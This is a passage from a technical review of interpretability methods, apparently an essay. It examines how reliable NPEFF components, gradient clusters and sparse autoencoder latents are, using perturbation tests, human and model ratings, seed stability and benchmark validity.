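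For a parameter change of length 1 along $u$, the quantity $\delta^\top F\delta$ is 0.25 on the ten examples with A's factor and zero on the others. The average is 0.025, so the ratio for top examples is 10. For a change of the same length along the contrast $(u-v)/\sqrt2$, the quantity is 0.38 on the two examples with both factors and 0.125 on the sixteen with one. The average is about 0.028, so the ratio is nearly 14. The contrast scores higher than the real factor because few examples involve both answers. Removing overlap wouldn't help, because the contrast has a cosine of 0.71 with $u$ and the procedure does not act on directions that close.

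Checking how each answer's logit changes would help more than measuring the KL divergence, which doesn't show whether a logit rose or fell. Moving along $u$ changes A's logit but not B's, while moving along the contrast raises one and lowers the other. Even this test wouldn't be conclusive, because a contrast can also be a real factor.

An intervention can also have a large effect because it disturbs too much, as may have happened when Mayner removed the coactivation groups. Rosser's count of bulleted lists doesn't measure what else the steering changed. NPEFF's test has an advantage here because it includes a comparison with random examples.

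Suppose a component is one factor, such as whatever SmolLM2 does with questions about the year someone died. The network might look up each person's date separately and share only the step that outputs a year, or it might use one mechanism to retrieve everyone's date. Disturbing the component could produce the same ratio in both cases. Matena and Raffel accept that their test does not prove that a model implements a particular algorithm. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would need an intervention that would lead to a different answer under each, such as replacing the internal representation of Mozart with that of Elvis just before the shared step.

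## Human judgement and repeated runs

The component for the year someone died is easy to interpret because its top questions are nearly the same except for the name. Most components are harder to interpret. Before relying on a list of them, a researcher should know whether people can tell what each one stands for and whether another run of the same method would find it again.

### Rating NPEFF's components

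Matena and Raffel asked two people and a language model, Gemini 3 Thinking, to look for themes in NPEFF's components for Yahoo Answers and TriviaQA. For each task, they prepared 50 groups containing the top five examples of a component and 50 groups containing five random examples. Each rater answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the examples in each group shared a theme, and briefly described any theme they saw. "Maybe" counted as "yes".

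| | Yahoo | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| People: theme in a component's top examples | 78% | 90% |
| People: theme in random examples | 3% | 1% |
| Agreement between the two people | 89% | 93% |
| Gemini: theme in a component's top examples | 96% | 88% |
| Gemini: theme in random examples | 0% | 0% |

Gemini also saw themes in 92 per cent of the Yahoo components for GPT-2 Medium, and again in none of the random groups.

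The agreement figures include the random groups, on which nearly everyone answered "no", so agreement about the components was lower. On Yahoo, the two people disagreed about 11 of the 100 groups. They gave only about three positive answers on random groups, so at least eight of the disagreements were about components. Even so, both saw a theme in about 35 of the 50 components.

The raters saw no SAE latents or gradient clusters, so the study can't rank the methods. It also didn't check the descriptions, for example by using them to predict which other questions a component would be strong on. Random examples are a weak baseline, because any method that groups similar questions would beat them.

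### Patterns in random directions

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, used a harder comparison. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and recorded one final-layer activation of 768 numbers for each sentence. For each of 25 neurons, meaning single positions among those 768 numbers, they collected the ten sentences with the highest values. They did the same for 33 random directions, ranking sentences by the dot product of the direction and the activation, and added 29 sets of random sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns without knowing whether they were seeing top sentences or random ones.

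Both annotators found a pattern for 80 per cent of the neurons, 82 per cent of the random directions and 14 per cent of the random sets. The patterns covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. So a visible pattern is good evidence that the sentences are not a random sample, but no evidence that the direction is special.

This is partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close to each other and have something in common. Fisher matrices may behave the same way. If similar questions have similar records, even a random vector $h$ would pick out similar questions as the most sensitive along it. Adding the top examples of random vectors to the rating study would show how many of NPEFF's themes arise this way.

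A neuron's apparent meaning also changed with the dataset. One neuron's top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. NPEFF draws each component and its top examples from the same single dataset.

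### Testing a description on new examples

For two components, Matena and Raffel also measured coefficients on examples they had altered or written. One of these, an SST2 component, seems to represent praise of someone's work on a film, usually a director's or an actor's. SmolLM2 predicted "Positive" for all of the component's top 128 examples, and 106 of them name a person.

They had Gemini rewrite these examples. Making the reviews negative lowered the average coefficient from 0.192 to 0.014, while removing the names lowered it only to 0.094. This is good evidence that the praise matters more than the name. The drop can't simply result from a changed prediction, because on a task with two answers, NPEFF's record doesn't depend on which answer the model predicts.

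Yet new reviews that fit the description perfectly, such as ones praising Streep's technical skill or Dafoe's mesmerising performance, had a coefficient of zero. In one case, part of a review had a coefficient of 0.120 even though the full review had a coefficient of zero. Matena and Raffel suggest that the component may require some further property, or that other aspects of these reviews may affect the network more.

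The factorisation itself could also produce the zeros. It fits all the components to each record jointly, so if the others already account for an example's sensitivity along $h_j$, the best coefficient for component $j$ is zero. This is how the second component lost most of its coefficient in the earlier two-parameter example. Computing $h_j^\top F h_j$ for the new reviews would show whether the network is sensitive along $h_j$ despite the zero coefficients.

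The other component, from Yahoo, shows this competition more clearly. Its top examples ask about someone's favourite thing, such as a Coldplay song. Changing "favorite" to "least favorite" in the top 128 questions lowered the average coefficient from 0.259 to 0.196, but changing it to "preferred" lowered it to 0.109. The component therefore depends more on the word "favorite" than on its meaning. That may be reasonable for a network classifying questions by topic, since a question about someone's least favourite song is still about music.

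The component had a coefficient of zero on "What is your favorite song?", which names no particular band. Two other components have questions of this kind among their top examples, and Matena and Raffel suggest that the Yahoo component applies when no more specialised one exists. If so, an accurate description would have to mention the other components as well as "questions about favourite things". If another run produced the same vector but different other components, the vector could have high coefficients on different questions.

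### Five runs of NPEFF

Matena and Raffel ran the factorisation from five random starting points on SST2 and CLINC150. To compare two runs, they paired the components one to one to maximise total similarity, then averaged the similarity over the pairs. They did this separately for two measures, the cosine similarity between the components' coefficients across all examples and the cosine similarity between their pseudo-Fisher vectors.

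| Components | SST2, coefficients | SST2, vectors | CLINC150, coefficients | CLINC150, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 128 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Runs with more components agreed less, especially on SST2. Matena and Raffel think this simpler task may have fewer major factors, so that extra components pick up minor and noisier ones.

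They also conclude that the vectors are more consistent than the coefficients, but the two scores have different chance levels, which they don't report. Non-negative coefficients are somewhat similar by chance, and vectors can be similar for reasons unrelated to any particular factor, such as the network's general preference for "Positive" on SST2. The average similarity between unpaired components would give a rough baseline for each score.

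An average can also hide differences between components. A score of 0.61 could mean that every component changed somewhat, or that most stayed the same and the rest had no counterpart. The second case would be much better for a researcher, who could keep the components that recur and discard the others.

The tuning scores barely changed between runs. On SST2, the share of prediction-tuned components stayed between 69.1 and 71.7 per cent, and the share of LnP-tuned ones between 14.6 and 16.0 per cent. A researcher could therefore reproduce the published scores almost exactly with a noticeably different list of components. The five runs differed only in the starting values of the factorisation. Using different random projections or a different sample of examples would probably change the components more.

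### Splitting

The components also change when a researcher increases their number. Matena and Raffel found that general components tend to *split* into several components for narrower behaviours. They compared runs with between 32 and 512 components, matching each component in a larger run to the most similar one in a smaller run. Almost every component in the smaller run received at least one match.

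This procedure assigns every new component to an old one, even if it represents something new. The share of matches that keep a prediction-tuned component's prediction is better evidence of splitting. It averaged 86 per cent on SST2 and 47 per cent on CLINC150. Across pairs of runs, the SST2 share ranged from 81 to 91 per cent. The CLINC150 share was lowest, at 26 per cent, between the runs with 32 and 128 components, and was close to 69 per cent between the runs with 256 and 512.

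The lower average, on CLINC150, is arguably the stronger evidence, because the dataset has 151 intents and matching components at random would rarely preserve their tuning. On SST2, SmolLM2 is so biased towards "Positive" that most of the prediction-tuned components are presumably tuned to it, and random matches could preserve the tuning more than half the time. The smallest run's low value is unsurprising, because 32 components can't cover 151 intents unless many of them cover several.

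None of this identifies a correct number of components. On CLINC150 requests that NPEFF had not used to learn its vectors, the unexplained share of the records' squared norm fell from 63 per cent with 32 components to 39 per cent with 2,048, and it was still falling. The uniqueness theorems apply to a decomposition with a given number of components, so they don't help choose that number. Matena and Raffel treat the number as a choice of how much detail a researcher wants.

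A general component and its narrower versions might all be accurate, just as "dog" and "border collie" can both describe the same animal. The network would then have several correct lists of factors, at different levels of detail. Alternatively, it might have a definite set of mechanisms that NPEFF splits into fragments when it has more components than it needs. Disturbing one of the narrower components alone could help distinguish these cases, because fragments of one mechanism should be hard to disturb separately. The published perturbation test can't do this because it also disturbs the component's close neighbours.

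SAEs raise the same difficulty. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the dictionary directions of other SAEs. They found that a latent in a large SAE is often a combination of latents from a smaller one, so enlarging an SAE does not lead to indivisible units. They also argue that the sets of latents SAEs find are incomplete. They suggest, among other things, choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

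### SAEs from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Each had about 33,000 latents and was trained on activations from one MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as *shared* if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

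Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared between runs. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 per cent. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any other run.

Some latents that a second run missed had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore leaves out concepts that people would recognise. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a list of what the model uses. They attribute the differences between runs to the many local optima of the training loss, which fits Tang and colleagues' proof that partial minima are common.

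Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in other runs. They counted a latent as reappearing if another run had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

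The 52 per cent can't be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, because it ignores the encoder and depends on many runs instead of two. Even for the same pair of SAEs, the result depends on the score used. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three scores: the average cosine with the nearest latent, the share of latents with that cosine above 0.7, and the share that meet a strict criterion like Paulo and Belrose's. A latent with a decoder cosine of 0.75 and an encoder cosine of 0.5 would count towards the second score but not the third. NPEFF's averages are on yet another scale, so we can't use these figures to tell whether NPEFF or an SAE is more stable.

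GPT-2's predictions seem to depend less on the unstable latents. These are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable latent to compensate. Removing the stable ones still damaged the predictions far more. Descriptions written by language models mentioned parts of words for 39 per cent of the unstable latents and 11 per cent of the stable ones.

Latents that are unstable across runs still span largely the same subspace. Suppose several features lie in one plane, as the days of the week might if a model represents them as a circle. Many sets of directions can describe that plane about equally well, and each run may find a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by planting 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a shared plane. Features outside the plane recurred in nearly every run, while those inside it recurred about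 a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

More training helps up to a point, but about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after training on ten billion tokens. Stability can also depend heavily on how many latents are active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 per cent of latents were stable with 64 active, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. The same study predicts which latents are stable from six statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the prediction ranks them correctly 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a prediction based only on how often a latent is active. Researchers who can't do several runs could use this to decide which latents to trust.

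Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable, with up to 81 per cent of latents stable and almost none unstable. But such SAEs did poorly at recovering planted features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark.

Runs can also agree because they share an initialization. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in a large public collection for the Gemma 2 models had the same initial seed, which may explain why another study found that latents matched well between layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of the archetypal SAE design to shared initial weights.

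The best argument for repeating runs is a control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of those latents could still score highly, so a researcher relying on them alone might not have noticed that the network had learned nothing.

Nobody appears to have published a study of how gradient clusters vary with the random seed, although k-means also depends on its starting centres. Such a study would take little computing time, since Matena and Raffel needed less than a minute to cluster each dataset once they had the gradients. The adjusted Rand index could compare the resulting groupings, and its scores would be easier to interpret than NPEFF's because the index corrects for chance.

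### Equal scores and different latents

Two SAEs can do equally well on benchmarks without having the same latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. The smaller amounts were often enough to come close to the 500-million-token SAEs in reconstruction and in probing with a single latent. Far fewer of the latents themselves matched. The table gives the share that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion on Gemma-2-2B:

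| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The study varies the amount of data rather than the seed, and it doesn't compare two SAEs that were both trained on 500 million tokens. If two such SAEs shared only 40 per cent of their latents, an overlap of 29 per cent would be fairly close to the most we could expect.

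The true agreement between independent runs could be even lower, because the SAEs seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely by chance among thousands of latents.

Chanin's tests on planted features suggest how benchmark scores can hide such differences. A probe that could use 16 latents to detect a single planted feature was more than 99 per cent accurate for almost all of the 35 trained SAEs, even though the SAEs' mean correlation coefficients ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The probing test was too easy to separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

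Other tests can rank SAEs in the wrong order. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a probe trained on two concepts that always occur together, such as a profession and a gender. The test then removes the latents linked to the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the planted features, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher at the standard setting. When the test removed 500 latents instead of ten, SAEs with better directions tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64).

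The benchmarks also rank similar SAEs inconsistently. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.44 for four SAEs with very different designs but 0.08 for four variants of one design, so the top-ranked variant would often depend on the test.

The benchmark closest to human judgement tests whether a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent is active. On a public SAE, its score averaged 0.839 over five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.004. But Chanin could not check the benchmark against planted features, because synthetic activations have no accompanying text for a language model to describe.
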